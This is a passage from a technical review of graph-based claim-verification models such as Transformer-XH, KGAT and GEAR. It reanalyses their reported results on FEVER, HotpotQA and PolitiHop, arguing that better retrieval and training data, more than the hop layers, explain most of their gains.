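$$A_1 = (1,0,0) + 0.73\,(0,1,0) + 0.27\,(0,0,1) = (1,\ 0.73,\ 0.27).$$

B attends equally to A and C, so it becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5). C mirrors A and becomes (0.27, 0.73, 1). After one layer, all three vectors contain something of all three facts. In the second layer, A draws on the updated versions of B and C:

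$$A_2 = (1,\,0.73,\,0.27) + 0.73\,(0.5,\,1,\,0.5) + 0.27\,(0.27,\,0.73,\,1) \approx (1.44,\ 1.66,\ 0.90).$$

Without the edge between A and C, the graph is a line from A to B to C. A's only neighbour is B, so B gets all its attention. After one layer, A's vector is (1, 1, 0), which contains nothing from C. B still becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5), but it passes what it received from C to A only in the second layer.

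| Vector of sentence A | All sentences connected | Line from A to B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| After one layer | (1, 0.73, 0.27) | (1, 1, 0) |
| After two layers | (1.44, 1.66, 0.90) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |

Information takes two layers to pass between sentences that are two edges apart in a line graph, but only one if every sentence is connected to every other. In the fully connected graph, a second layer only changes how much each sentence contributes.

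Even with all three facts in one vector, the network must still match the EP that Columbia reissued with Mayer's debut, and the Columbia in B with the one in C, to draw the conclusion. If C had described a different record company, the simplified numbers could be the same. A real model would have to keep the names in its vectors and learn to compare them.

### What separate processing saves

Attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the input's length. Liu and colleagues allow up to 130 tokens for each node. For five nodes of that length, the number of token pairs in each layer is

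$$5 \times 130^2 = 84{,}500 \ \text{ separately}, \qquad (5 \times 130)^2 = 422{,}500 \ \text{ joined}.$$

Extra hop attention adds only 20 pairs to the first figure, since each of the five CLS vectors attends to the other four. In general, processing *n* texts of equal length separately divides the number of pairs by *n*. For 28 texts, the number of sentences in an average PolitiHop article, there would be 1/28 as many pairs.

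The reduction in total computation is much smaller, because most of BERT's computation on texts this short consists of operations on individual tokens, which grow only in proportion to length. In total, joining the five texts takes only about 11% more arithmetic than processing them separately. With 28 texts of 130 tokens, joining them would take about 74% more.

A joined input can also be shorter than the separate inputs combined, because it includes the claim only once. BERT-Concat's limit of 256 tokens gives at most 65,536 token pairs, fewer than the 84,500 for five separate nodes. The reduction comes partly from shortening the evidence, but saving computation is still not a strong reason on its own to use a graph on FEVER.

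KGAT compares words across nodes, which adds back many of the comparisons avoided by encoding each node separately. With five nodes of 130 tokens, each compared with every node including itself, it needs 25 tables of 16,900 similarities, or 422,500 in all. Joining the five texts would produce the same number of token pairs, but BERT would compare them in each of its 12 layers, while KGAT computes its similarities only once, after BERT.

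Another advantage of processing sentences separately is that they have no order. In a joined text, one sentence has to come first, and the network may treat it differently for that reason. *Graph-KV* (2025) applies a similar idea to large language models. It processes passages separately, then lets each one attend to the passages linked to it. Passages that aren't linked to each other share the same range of positions, so none comes first.

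### One vector per sentence

The main drawback of the design is that all information passed from one sentence to another has to go through a single vector. In Transformer-XH, a node of 130 tokens has 130 vectors of 768 numbers each, but only one of those vectors is used in the exchange between nodes.

*On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020) describes a more severe version of this problem in graph networks generally, called over-squashing. In a large graph, the number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with each layer, while the vector that holds their information stays the same size. Models then tend to learn from nearby nodes and lose information from distant ones. A FEVER graph avoids this exponential growth because it has only five nodes, all directly connected, but compressing each sentence into one vector still loses detail.

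How much this matters depends on the claim. For the claim that Grant worked with Washington, the vector for Grant's sentence must preserve his date of birth accurately enough for the network to compare it with Washington's date of death. The claim is part of the input and names both men, so BERT can at least learn to keep dates. The John Mayer claim is harder because it doesn't name Columbia Records. When BERT processes sentence B on its own, nothing in the input shows that another sentence will be about the same company, so the vector has to preserve the name along with every other detail that might be useful.

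In a joined input, the two mentions of Columbia can attend to each other directly from the first layer. KGAT falls between the two designs. Its messages are also single vectors, but it computes them by comparing the sender's words with the recipient's, so a shared name can influence the message.

### Why layers are not inference steps

Zhao and colleagues describe one layer of extra hop attention as one step along the graph's edges, so a model with *L* layers can use information from up to *L* hops away. This is accurate as a description of distance in the graph. *HOPPER* (2026), a paper on graph models, likewise states that a network needs at least *r* layers to use information from a node *r* edges away.

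In a fully connected graph, every node is one edge from every other. *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?* (2020) points out that graph attention then becomes ordinary self-attention, because only missing edges make a model ignore some nodes at a given step. Transformer-XH uses a fully connected graph on FEVER, so its extra hop component is a small Transformer whose input tokens are five sentences.

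Leaving out edges can greatly improve accuracy when a graph has many nodes. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (Petersen, Mazzoleni et al., 2026) tested three-layer Transformers on questions about a network of film facts with 43,000 entities. On questions that required three steps, a model that could attend to any node got 12.9% right. A model whose layers could attend only along real connections between facts got 85.4% right, because information had to travel one step at a time.

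The choice of edges seems to matter less when there are only a few passages. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, Zhao and colleagues got similar results whether they connected pages by their hyperlinks or connected all of them. Sparse edges can also leave out a necessary path. One question asked where the World Cup was held when Algeria first reached the round of 16. One page gave the year, 2014, and another gave that year's host, Brazil, but the graph had no link from the first page to the second, and the model answered Spain.

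A model with enough layers can still learn to take inference steps in order, even if the graph doesn't require this. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer Transformer on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle mixed five chains of the form "A leads to B, B leads to C", and the model had to find the end of one chain from its beginning. For the first several hundred training steps, it guessed among the five possible ends. After about 800 steps, its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%. By then the second layer was finding the middle of the right chain, and the third was using it to find the end. The number of layers stayed the same throughout training, so it can't explain why the model began to reason step by step.

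The number of layers isn't a reliable measure of how many steps a model can take, either. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a Transformer can carry out *k* lookups, each depending on the one before, with only ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, so six layers are enough for sixteen lookups. This is possible because, once the network has worked out where two steps lead from each position, it can combine two of those jumps to cover four. The result is a counterexample to Petersen and colleagues' argument that even unrestricted attention needs layers in proportion to the number of hops.

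Trained models don't necessarily find the shorter method. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that altered the intermediate results inside language models trained on chains of facts. Changes to the first result mattered most in the first layer, and changes to later results mattered in later layers, so these models apparently took about one step at a time. Evidence from more ordinary tasks is less clear. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier research that found no sign that language models use later layers to combine partial results when a question needs several steps.

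It is therefore risky to use the number of layers that works best to infer how a claim-verification model reasons. On claims that one sentence can't settle, Zhou and colleagues got their best results with two layers of exchange, and concluded that such claims require "multi-step evidence propagation". Ostrowski and colleagues found that using more than one hop layer improved results on PolitiHop, and took this as support for the view that the task is multi-hop. But both teams used fully connected graphs, where one layer is enough to combine information from any two sentences.

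A second round might help for other reasons. In Transformer-XH, it lets the network change the message a sentence sends after reprocessing its words with information from the first round. It also adds trainable parameters and another chance to filter out irrelevant sentences, both of which could help even with claims that need only one piece of evidence. A gain from extra layers is therefore only weak evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

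Adding the evidence gradually is a more direct way to represent steps. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* criticises models that put all the evidence into one fixed graph, and instead builds a series of graphs. The first contains the claim and the first sentence retrieved, the second adds the next sentence, and so on. The system processes each graph with the GraphFormers design, then merges the results with learned weights. Replacing the series with a single graph lowered accuracy on HoVer by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The series also adds sentences in the order they were retrieved, which may not match their order in an argument.

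## What the graph models gained on FEVER and HotpotQA

On FEVER's test set, the graph model KGAT scored 3.8 points higher than BERT did when given the evidence as one joined text. Part of that gain came from better sentence retrieval. All the systems in this table use the base version of BERT to reach a verdict.

| System | Sentence retriever | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Concat (joined sentences) | ESIM | 71.01 | 65.64 |
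| GEAR | ESIM | 71.60 | 67.10 |
| KGAT | ESIM | 72.48 | 68.16 |
| KGAT | BERT | 72.81 | 69.40 |
| Transformer-XH | BERT | 72.39 | 69.07 |

*Kernel Graph Attention Network for Fact Verification* (Liu, Xiong and Sun, 2019), an early version of the KGAT paper, reports results with two retrievers. One is ESIM, an older neural network for comparing two sentences, and the other is a newer retriever based on BERT. With ESIM, KGAT beat BERT-Concat by 2.52 points, and switching to the BERT-based retriever added another 1.24.

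Verdicts improved less than FEVER scores did. GEAR's label accuracy was only 0.59 points above BERT-Concat's, although its FEVER score was 1.46 points higher. Zhou and colleagues noticed that models good at recognising NOT ENOUGH INFO claims tend to have higher FEVER scores. The FEVER score requires no evidence for those claims, so a model can gain on them without getting better at combining sentences.

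A much simpler system by Soleimani, Monz and Worring did nearly as well. It used BERT to judge each sentence separately, then merged the verdicts with a fixed rule. Subramanian and Lee list its test score with base BERT as 68.50, above GEAR's and less than a point below KGAT's.

### The 19-point gap on multi-evidence claims

The main evidence that Transformer-XH reasons across sentences comes from FEVER's development set, where researchers can separate claims that need one sentence of evidence from those that need several. Zhao and colleagues reported a FEVER score of 58.47 on multi-evidence claims, compared with 39.23 for KGAT.

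| Model and evidence | Single-evidence: label accuracy | Single-evidence: FEVER score | Multi-evidence: label accuracy | Multi-evidence: FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT, ESIM retriever | 80.33 | 78.07 | 65.92 | 39.23 |
| Transformer-XH, BERT retriever | 81.84 | 81.31 | 86.58 | 58.47 |
| KGAT, gold evidence supplied | 82.62 | 82.62 | 85.15 | 85.15 |

The two models had different evidence. On the development set, ESIM's top five sentences contained a complete evidence set for 86.72% of the claims that need one, while the BERT retriever's did for 94.37%, a difference of about 1,020 claims. Transformer-XH's lead is 745 claims (377 multi-evidence and 368 single-evidence), so the better retriever found more than enough extra evidence to account for it.

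KGAT's results with gold evidence show how much retrieval matters. Given the right sentences, its score rose from 39.23 to 85.15 on multi-evidence claims, eliminating about three-quarters of its losses there, but by only 4.55 points on single-evidence claims.

When Liu and colleagues gave KGAT the gold evidence, it was also more accurate on multi-evidence claims than on single-evidence ones. Transformer-XH's label accuracy on the development set shows the same surprising pattern, but KGAT's shows the opposite one when ESIM retrieved the evidence.

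### A check on the figures

The accuracy on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which neither team reported, provides a check on whether these numbers belong together. Each label makes up a third of the development set, and 85.3% of the claims that need evidence are single-evidence. If *O* is a model's overall score, *S* its score on single-evidence claims and *M* its score on multi-evidence claims, then its score *N* on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims is

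$$N = 3O - 2\,(0.853\,S + 0.147\,M).$$

Label accuracy and the FEVER score are identical for these claims, so both should give the same *N*.

| Figures used | *N* from label accuracy | *N* from FEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XH | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| KGAT, as Zhao and colleagues list it | 77.6% | 82.9% |
| KGAT, ESIM figures only | 70.1% | 70.1% |

The figures Zhao and colleagues report for Transformer-XH are consistent with each other, which also suggests that they divided the claims the same way as Liu and colleagues. The figures they report for KGAT are inconsistent because they combine overall scores from the BERT retriever with split scores from ESIM. Zhao and colleagues write that Transformer-XH loses to KGAT mainly on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. The mismatched figures would give that impression, but with ESIM, KGAT was only about one point better on those claims.

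Neither team published KGAT's multi-evidence score with the newer retriever, though a rough estimate is possible. The new retriever raised KGAT's overall development score from 71.61 to 75.88, or by 854 claims. If KGAT did as well on single-evidence claims as it had with gold evidence, those claims would account for 517 of the 854. The other 337 must then be multi-evidence or NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. If they were all multi-evidence, KGAT's score on those would have risen to about 56%, close to Transformer-XH's 58%. If KGAT instead became five points more accurate on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, its multi-evidence score could have stayed the same. The first case seems more likely, since a better retriever should help most with claims that need several sentences.

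On the same retrieved sentences, KGAT scored slightly higher overall, 75.88 to 74.98 on the development set and 69.40 to 69.07 on the test set. The test scores are effectively tied, since they differ by only 66 of 19,998 claims.

### Gold evidence in the development inputs

The newer retriever's development results may also be too high. Liu and colleagues write that they built the training and development sets "with golden evidence and higher ranked evidence with sentence retrieval". Adding gold evidence is common in training, where it gives the model examples of sufficient evidence, but in the development set it would supply sentences that the system had not retrieved.

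The recall figures suggest that this happened. Liu and colleagues used the same method of document retrieval as Zhou and colleagues, whose oracle FEVER score for it (assuming perfect later stages) was 93.33%. A third of the claims need no evidence and count as correct automatically, so the share *r* of the remaining claims with all the necessary pages is

$$r = \frac{0.9333 - 1/3}{2/3} \approx 0.90.$$

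A sentence retriever can find complete evidence for at most about 90% of claims if the pages for the other 10% are missing. The BERT retriever's 94.37% is above that limit, so some of its sentences probably came from a source other than the retrieved pages.

Other systems' results suggest the same. Kruengkrai, Yamagishi and Wang trained another BERT retriever on the same kind of document results and reached only 88.64% (*A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking*, 2021). KGAT's recall also fell by 6.9 points between the development and test sets. In a comparison in *From Relevance to Utility* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), six of the eight earlier retrievers with recall figures for both sets lost between 1.9 and 2.5 points.

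If Liu and colleagues had put the gold sentences directly into every claim's final five, recall should have been almost 100%. They may instead have added them to the pool from which the retriever chose, which would make the gold sentences more likely to be selected but not certain to be. This is an inference from the figures, but the limit set by document retrieval makes them hard to explain if no gold sentences were added.

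Liu and colleagues noticed the unusual gap between development and test results, and used ESIM retrieval in their later experiments to avoid it. Those experiments included the split by number of sentences, so KGAT scored its 39.23 with ESIM retrieval, while Transformer-XH scored its 58.47 with the retriever Liu and colleagues had set aside.

Another oddity is that Transformer-XH was almost as accurate on claims without a complete evidence set as on claims with one. At a recall of 94.37%, about 750 claims lacked a complete set. Transformer-XH gave the correct verdict for about 81% of these, compared with 83% of claims with complete evidence. KGAT with ESIM was correct on 83% of claims with complete evidence but only 44% of those without.

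A model cannot reach a correct verdict by combining the necessary sentences if one of them is missing. Transformer-XH may have used valid evidence that the annotators missed, or guessed from the claim and partial evidence. Or its input may have contained gold sentences that were not among the five submitted for scoring. Whatever the cause, the 19-point gap is poor evidence that Transformer-XH is better than KGAT at multi-sentence reasoning.

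### Comparisons with the same evidence

Zhang and colleagues trained a new retriever to find evidence useful for reaching a verdict, then gave the same retrieved sentences to several older verdict models. These are the models' FEVER scores on the test set.

| Verdict model | Its original evidence | The same new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Pair (one sentence at a time) | 65.18 | 68.03 |
| BERT-Concat (joined sentences) | 65.64 | 68.16 |
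| GEAR | 67.10 | 67.49 |
| Plain graph attention | 67.56 | 69.43 |
| KGAT | 69.40 | 69.61 |

With the same evidence, KGAT's lead over BERT-Concat shrank from 3.76 points to 1.45, and GEAR fell behind both of the simple systems. The new retriever returns fewer irrelevant sentences, so part of the graph models' original advantage may have come from ignoring such sentences better.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the graph models, though. Zhang and colleagues trained their retriever on feedback from a BERT model that reads joined sentences, so the evidence it retrieves may suit BERT-Concat particularly well. Plain graph attention and KGAT still outperformed BERT-Concat.

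### How much the graph itself added

Liu and colleagues also compared KGAT with plain graph attention, the same model without the kernels that match words between sentences. With sentences selected by ESIM, the kernels raised the FEVER score from 38.21 to 39.23 on multi-evidence claims and from 77.42 to 78.07 on single-evidence claims.

The gain on multi-evidence claims is about 20 out of 1,960, and label accuracy on them fell slightly, from 66.12 to 65.92. Most of the gain came from the edge kernels, which control what information passes from one sentence to another. On their own, they added 0.87 points on multi-evidence claims but only 0.16 on single-evidence ones. This would be expected if they helped combine evidence, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. With gold evidence, the full set of kernels added 0.76 points on multi-evidence claims and 0.66 on single-evidence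 ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested the graph in GEAR by removing the layers in which sentences exchange information. They used a "difficult" subset of the development set that excluded claims one sentence could settle. Accuracy with the claim-weighted aggregator was 66.17% with none of these layers, 67.13% with one, 67.44% with two and 66.53% with three.

But this subset is a weak test of combining evidence. Of its 7,870 claims, 6,666 are labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. Zhou and colleagues kept these because a model has to consider all the retrieved sentences before concluding that they are insufficient. Only the other 1,204 claims, or 15%, have evidence that needs combining. The gain from two layers is about 100 claims, and it could have come entirely from recognising insufficient evidence more often.

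The number 1,204 is also well below the 1,960 multi-evidence claims that Liu and colleagues counted in the same development set. Perhaps some of the 1,960 claims have an alternative evidence set with only one sentence, and Zhou and colleagues' filter would have removed those claims. If so, even the multi-evidence split includes claims that a model can judge from one sentence.

### Transformer-XH on HotpotQA

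Zhao and colleagues did most of their detailed testing on HotpotQA, where a system must find Wikipedia pages and extract a short answer from them. The main measure is exact match, the percentage of questions where the system's answer is identical to the annotated one. Transformer-XH reached 54.0 on the development set, compared with 37.6 for CogQA, an earlier system that also uses a graph.

Retrieval again explains much of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues rebuilt CogQA with their own retriever, its score rose to 44.8. They also divided the questions into single-hop and multi-hop, counting a question as single-hop if a BERT model that reads one paragraph at a time could get at least part of the answer. By this test, 46% of the questions were single-hop.

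| System | Exact match, single-hop | Exact match, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| CogQA, original | 45.1 | 31.1 |
| CogQA with Zhao and colleagues' retriever | 52.0 | 38.6 |
| Transformer-XH | 62.2 | 46.8 |
| SR-MRS, a series of BERT models without a graph | 52.3 | 41.3 |
| Transformer-XH with SR-MRS's pages | 58.1 | 45.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that Transformer-XH has relative gains over CogQA of 39% on multi-hop questions and 27% on single-hop ones, and they take this as a sign of stronger multi-hop reasoning. However, their scores give gains of 50% and 38% over the original CogQA. With equal retrieval, the two gains are nearly the same, at 21% and 20%. In percentage points, Transformer-XH gained more on single-hop questions (10.2) than on multi-hop ones (8.2).

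The comparison with SR-MRS leads to the same conclusion. On the same pages, Transformer-XH was 10% better than SR-MRS on multi-hop questions and 11% better on single-hop ones, so its advantage was no greater on the questions that were supposed to need several steps.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the number of layers with extra hop attention, using only bridge questions, in which one page leads to another. F1 is more lenient, giving partial credit for overlapping words.

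| Layers with extra hop attention | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| 3 | 52.4 | 66.3 |
| 4 | 51.4 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 64.7 |
| 6 | 50.1 | 64.2 |

Three layers gave the best exact match and two the best F1, but scores varied by only 2.3 points. Other parts of the system mattered more. For example, Transformer-XH is also trained to predict which page contains the answer, and without that training, exact match fell from 52.4 to 43.2.

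The shape of the graph made little difference as long as it kept the useful connections:

- With one-way edges along Wikipedia's links, exact match was 52.4.
- With every page connected to every other, it was 51.0.
- With edges in both directions along the links, it was 50.6.
- With the pages in a random sequence, each connected only to its neighbours, it was 14.1.

The random sequence scored much lower than the 31.3 of a BERT model that read each page alone. Bad connections therefore seem to have hurt performance directly, in addition to cutting off useful information.

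A more direct test of the exchange between pages used a graph to choose the most promising page and then had BERT read that page alone. This scored 48.9, and Transformer-XH, which uses information from other pages as it reads, scored 3.5 points more. So on these questions, most of the improvement over BERT reading single pages came from choosing the right page, and a smaller part came from using the other pages to interpret it.

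The attention weights provide some further support. In a fully connected graph, the page with the answer attended more to pages with supporting facts than to pages in general, and the difference grew from the first layer to the third. The model had evidently learned which pages were related, though it might have found some answers without using that relationship.

### Later FEVER systems without graphs

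By 2021, systems without an explicit graph had overtaken the graph models on FEVER. These graph-free systems generally used larger successors to BERT, such as RoBERTa and ALBERT, so the fairest comparison is with versions of KGAT that also used these models.

| System | Language model | Explicit graph | Test FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | RoBERTa-large | Yes | 70.38 |
| HESM, from Subramanian and Lee | ALBERT-large | No | 71.48 |
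| KGAT with extra training on who or what words refer to | CorefRoBERTa | Yes | 72.30 |
| MLA, from Kruengkrai and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | No | 73.72 |

HESM retrieves evidence in two rounds and keeps it in separate sets. It combines the results of two methods, one that takes a weighted average of the verdicts from each set and one that first passes information between the sets through a small Transformer. Subramanian and Lee found that passing information between sets worked better on multi-evidence claims, while averaging worked better on claims that need only one sentence. Without the second method, the FEVER score on the development set fell from 73.44 to 71.96. Joining all the evidence into one text gave 72.13.

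MLA (multi-level attention) is the clearest challenge to the graph models, because Kruengkrai and colleagues also tested it on the same evidence as those models. Using base BERT and the sentences selected by ESIM, MLA had a FEVER score of 72.83 on the development set, compared with 71.61 for KGAT and 70.69 for GEAR. They concluded that complicated graphs may be unnecessary for claim verification.

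Exchanging information between sentences may still be necessary, since MLA does it too. MLA first runs BERT on each sentence separately, as the graph models do. Every word can then attend to the words of all five sentences, after which the sentences' CLS vectors attend to one another. This last step is much the same as attention in a fully connected graph, though MLA isn't called a graph model. Its main addition is the direct attention between words in different sentences.

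Removing either kind of attention alone lowered MLA's development score only slightly, from 73.78 to 73.20 without attention between words and to 73.41 without attention between CLS vectors. Kruengkrai and colleagues had also given rarer labels more weight in training, and removing that weighting lowered the score slightly more, to 73.14. Replacing base BERT with RoBERTa-large raised the score to 75.96, a larger change than any of these.

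ProoFVer, which checks claims by building proofs in a formal system called natural logic, later did better still. HyperAI's public ranking, *Fact Verification On Fever*, lists its FEVER score as 76.82, more than six points above KGAT's 70.4.

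## Transformer-XH on real political claims: the PolitiHop experiments

Better retrieval could explain most of Transformer-XH's lead on FEVER, so it is hard to tell from those results what its hop layers contribute. Ostrowski and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on PolitiHop. They gave the same PolitiFact articles to Transformer-XH and to a version of it without the extra hop attention. After both had trained on all the available political data, Transformer-XH's FEVER score was higher by two claims out of 200.

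### Two models that differ only in the hop layers

Both models process each sentence of an article together with the claim and the speaker's name, then take a weighted average of the sentences' verdicts. The simpler model, which Ostrowski and colleagues call BERT, bases each verdict on a single sentence. Transformer-XH first passes information between all the sentences through three layers of extra hop attention. If checking PolitiHop's claims requires combining sentences, Transformer-XH should perform clearly better.

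Each model outputs the six sentences it ranks as most important as evidence, because a single annotator marked about six per article. It still uses the whole article to predict the verdict.

The researchers trained the models with four passes through LIAR-PLUS, eight passes through PolitiHop, or four passes through LIAR-PLUS followed by four through PolitiHop. In each case, they kept the version with the best verdict F1 on the development set.

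F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the verdict "false", precision is the share of the model's "false" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of false claims that the model labels "false". Verdict F1 averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so the 21 true test claims together count as much as the roughly 150 false ones. A program that always answers "false" has a label accuracy of 75.0% on the test set, but its verdict F1 is 28.6 because it scores zero on the other two verdicts.

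### A lead of two claims

The table shows results on full articles. All columns except the last are for the 200 test claims.

| Training data | Model | Label accuracy | Verdict F1 | Evidence F1 | FEVER score | Development FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | BERT | 76.0 | 57.0 | 32.9 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| LIAR-PLUS | Transformer-XH | 79.5 | 56.3 | 30.3 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| PolitiHop | BERT | 76.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 24.5 | 31.9 |
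| PolitiHop | Transformer-XH | 75.5 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 23.5 | 34.8 |
| Both | BERT | 79.5 | 57.8 | 45.1 | 23.5 | 28.4 |
| Both | Transformer-XH | 80.5 | 57.3 | 47.2 | 24.5 | 38.3 |

After training on both datasets, Transformer-XH earned full credit for 49 test claims and BERT for 47. When the models were trained on either dataset alone, BERT earned full credit for two more claims than Transformer-XH, and BERT trained only on PolitiHop matched Transformer-XH's best score. BERT also had a slightly higher verdict F1 in all three comparisons.

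For a score of 24.5% on 200 claims, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.245 \times 0.755}{200}} \approx 0.06,$$

or six percentage points. Comparing the models claim by claim would be more precise, since both judged the same claims, but it could not rescue a lead this small. Even if they disagreed on only two claims and Transformer-XH won both, two coin tosses would be that one-sided half the time. Ostrowski and colleagues also trained each model only once, with the random seed fixed at 42, so their results don't show how much the scores would change if they trained the same model again.

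The development scores look much better for Transformer-XH, at 38.3 against 28.4, or 54 of 141 examples against 40. If the scores are treated as two independent samples, the margin of error for the difference is about 11 points, slightly more than the 9.9-point lead. A claim-by-claim comparison would probably narrow that margin. But each development example is one evidence set, and PolitiHop's training claims average 2.44 sets each, so the 141 examples may come from only about 58 claims. The researchers also used the development set to choose which version of each model to keep, so it is a less reliable test than the 200 held-out claims.

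The trained models scored lower on the test set than on the development set, which is odd because a test claim has about four alternative evidence sets, any of which is enough, while a development example has only one. Random guessing benefits from the extra evidence sets, with a FEVER score of 4.5 on the test set and 0.7 on the development set. (These figures follow a table in the appendix. The main results table has them the other way round, which doesn't fit the density of evidence in the two sets.) The paper doesn't explain why the trained models show the opposite pattern, so it is safer not to compare scores between the two sets.

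Ostrowski and colleagues list a verdict F1 of 76.3 for a human annotator, 19 points above Transformer-XH's best result in the table when trained on both datasets. The gap was much smaller for evidence, where the annotator's F1 was 52.4 and Transformer-XH's was 47.2. The evidence comparison may favor the model, though, because the annotator's selections were presumably compared with one other person's, while the model could get credit for matching either annotator.

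### What the training data contributed

Training data made far more difference than the hop layers. Adding LIAR-PLUS to PolitiHop raised test verdict F1 by 13 points for BERT and 14 for Transformer-XH, but changed their FEVER scores by only a point in either direction. Adding PolitiHop to LIAR-PLUS roughly doubled the FEVER scores but left verdict F1 almost unchanged. So the models seem to have learned to predict verdicts mainly from LIAR-PLUS, which has many more claims, and to choose evidence mainly from PolitiHop's annotations.

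The two models were also close when Ostrowski and colleagues tested them on LIAR-PLUS itself. Transformer-XH's verdict F1 was 72.6 and BERT's was 72.0, while BERT had the higher FEVER score, 14.5 to 13.4.

The models did not need to find the annotated evidence to predict verdicts well. In another experiment, the researchers trained them only to predict verdicts, not to select evidence. Transformer-XH's evidence F1 fell from 47.2 to 32.4, but its label accuracy rose slightly, from 80.5 to 81.5. BERT showed a similar pattern. Other sentences in an article can evidently be just as useful for predicting the verdict. One possible reason is that the journalist's wording reveals the verdict. *Recon, Answer, Verify* warns that fact-checking datasets often contain such cues, which would not exist when someone first checks a claim.

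When trained only on evidence, BERT's verdict F1 dropped to 40.7, while Transformer-XH's was 59.9, the largest gap in its favour on the test claims. This result is hard to interpret because the part of the model that outputs verdicts must have been trained at some point, perhaps during the LIAR-PLUS stage, but the paper doesn't explain when.

### Training on FEVER first

To test whether reasoning across sentences learned from FEVER would carry over to political claims, Ostrowski and colleagues trained Transformer-XH on FEVER before LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop. On the test set, label accuracy rose from 80.5 to 83.0 (five more correct verdicts), but the FEVER score, which counts claims with both a correct verdict and complete evidence, fell from 24.5 to 21.5 (six fewer claims). On the development set, every measure fell, with verdict F1 dropping from 64.6 to 48.6. They concluded that the model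 could not use any reasoning skills from FEVER.

Their main explanation is that the two datasets contain very different text. They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Here *x* would typically range over words, and the result is 0 if both datasets use every word equally often. The divergence from PolitiHop was 0.278 for FEVER and 0.063 for LIAR-PLUS. Ostrowski and colleagues also suggest two other reasons. A PolitiHop article contains several times as many sentences as the input for a FEVER claim, and FEVER has the label "not enough info" where PolitiHop has "half-true".

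The divergence confirms that Wikipedia and PolitiFact are written differently, but not that this difference caused the result. Or the model may have learned little multi-hop reasoning from FEVER, because one sentence settles most of FEVER's claims. HoVer also uses Wikipedia, but its claims need several documents, so training on it first would help to separate these explanations. The paper reports neither this experiment nor one using BERT with FEVER training, which would have shown whether the hop layers affected the outcome.

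### Distractors that share a name

Full articles contain many sentences that are not evidence. In the even-split setting, Ostrowski and colleagues kept all the evidence and at most as many other sentences, chosen at random. In the adversarial setting, they then replaced each of these other sentences with one from any PolitiFact article that mentions a person, place or organisation named in the evidence. A model that selects sentences just because they contain a familiar name should do badly in this setting.

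| Transformer-XH on test claims | Label accuracy | Verdict F1 | Evidence precision | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 82.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 31.0 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 56.4 | 76.0 | 33.5 |

Ostrowski and colleagues concluded that Transformer-XH is robust to shared names. It selected evidence more precisely in the adversarial setting, but this may be because the new distractors were easier to reject. The sentences they replaced came from an article about the claim, while a sentence from another article may mention the same senator but is usually about a different subject.

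The model got ten fewer verdicts right. Replacing the original distractors may have removed clues to the verdict, which would fit the results of training on verdicts alone, or the new sentences may have misled the model. The FEVER score also fell on the development set, from 52.5 to 46.8.

### Longer evidence sets

The comparison between short and long evidence sets is the most relevant to multi-hop reasoning, because Transformer-XH should gain most over BERT on long sets if its hop layers help combine evidence. Ostrowski and colleagues report both models' results on the adversarial development set, divided by the size of the evidence set and by how many names the evidence shares with the other sentences. They give only percentages, but the number of examples in each group can be calculated from them.

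| Group | Examples | Full credit, Transformer-XH | Full credit, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two evidence sentences | 82 | 61 (74.4%) | 51 (62.2%) |
| Three or more evidence sentences | 59 | 25 (42.4%) | 24 (40.7%) |
| Less than 40% of names shared | 61 | 38 (62.3%) | 36 (59.0%) |
| At least 40% of names shared | 69 | 42 (60.9%) | 34 (49.3%) |

Both models did worse on longer sets, partly because they had to fit more required sentences into the six they submitted. Transformer-XH led by ten examples on the shorter sets but by only one on the longer sets. Both models gave 39 correct verdicts on the longer sets. If Transformer-XH's advantage lay in combining evidence, one would expect its lead to be larger on the longer sets. However, the shorter group includes two-sentence sets, which may also need combining, and the paper doesn't separate them from single sentences.

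Shared names are a better explanation for Transformer-XH's lead over BERT. BERT's score fell by about ten points when many names overlapped, while Transformer-XH's hardly changed. Access to the other sentences might help a model identify one that is about something else, even if no verdict depends on joining two facts. The effect on verdicts was small, however. In the high-overlap group, Transformer-XH gave 49 correct verdicts and BERT gave 46, although BERT's verdict F1 fell from 62.0 to 47.5 as the overlap increased, compared with 63.6 for Transformer-XH.

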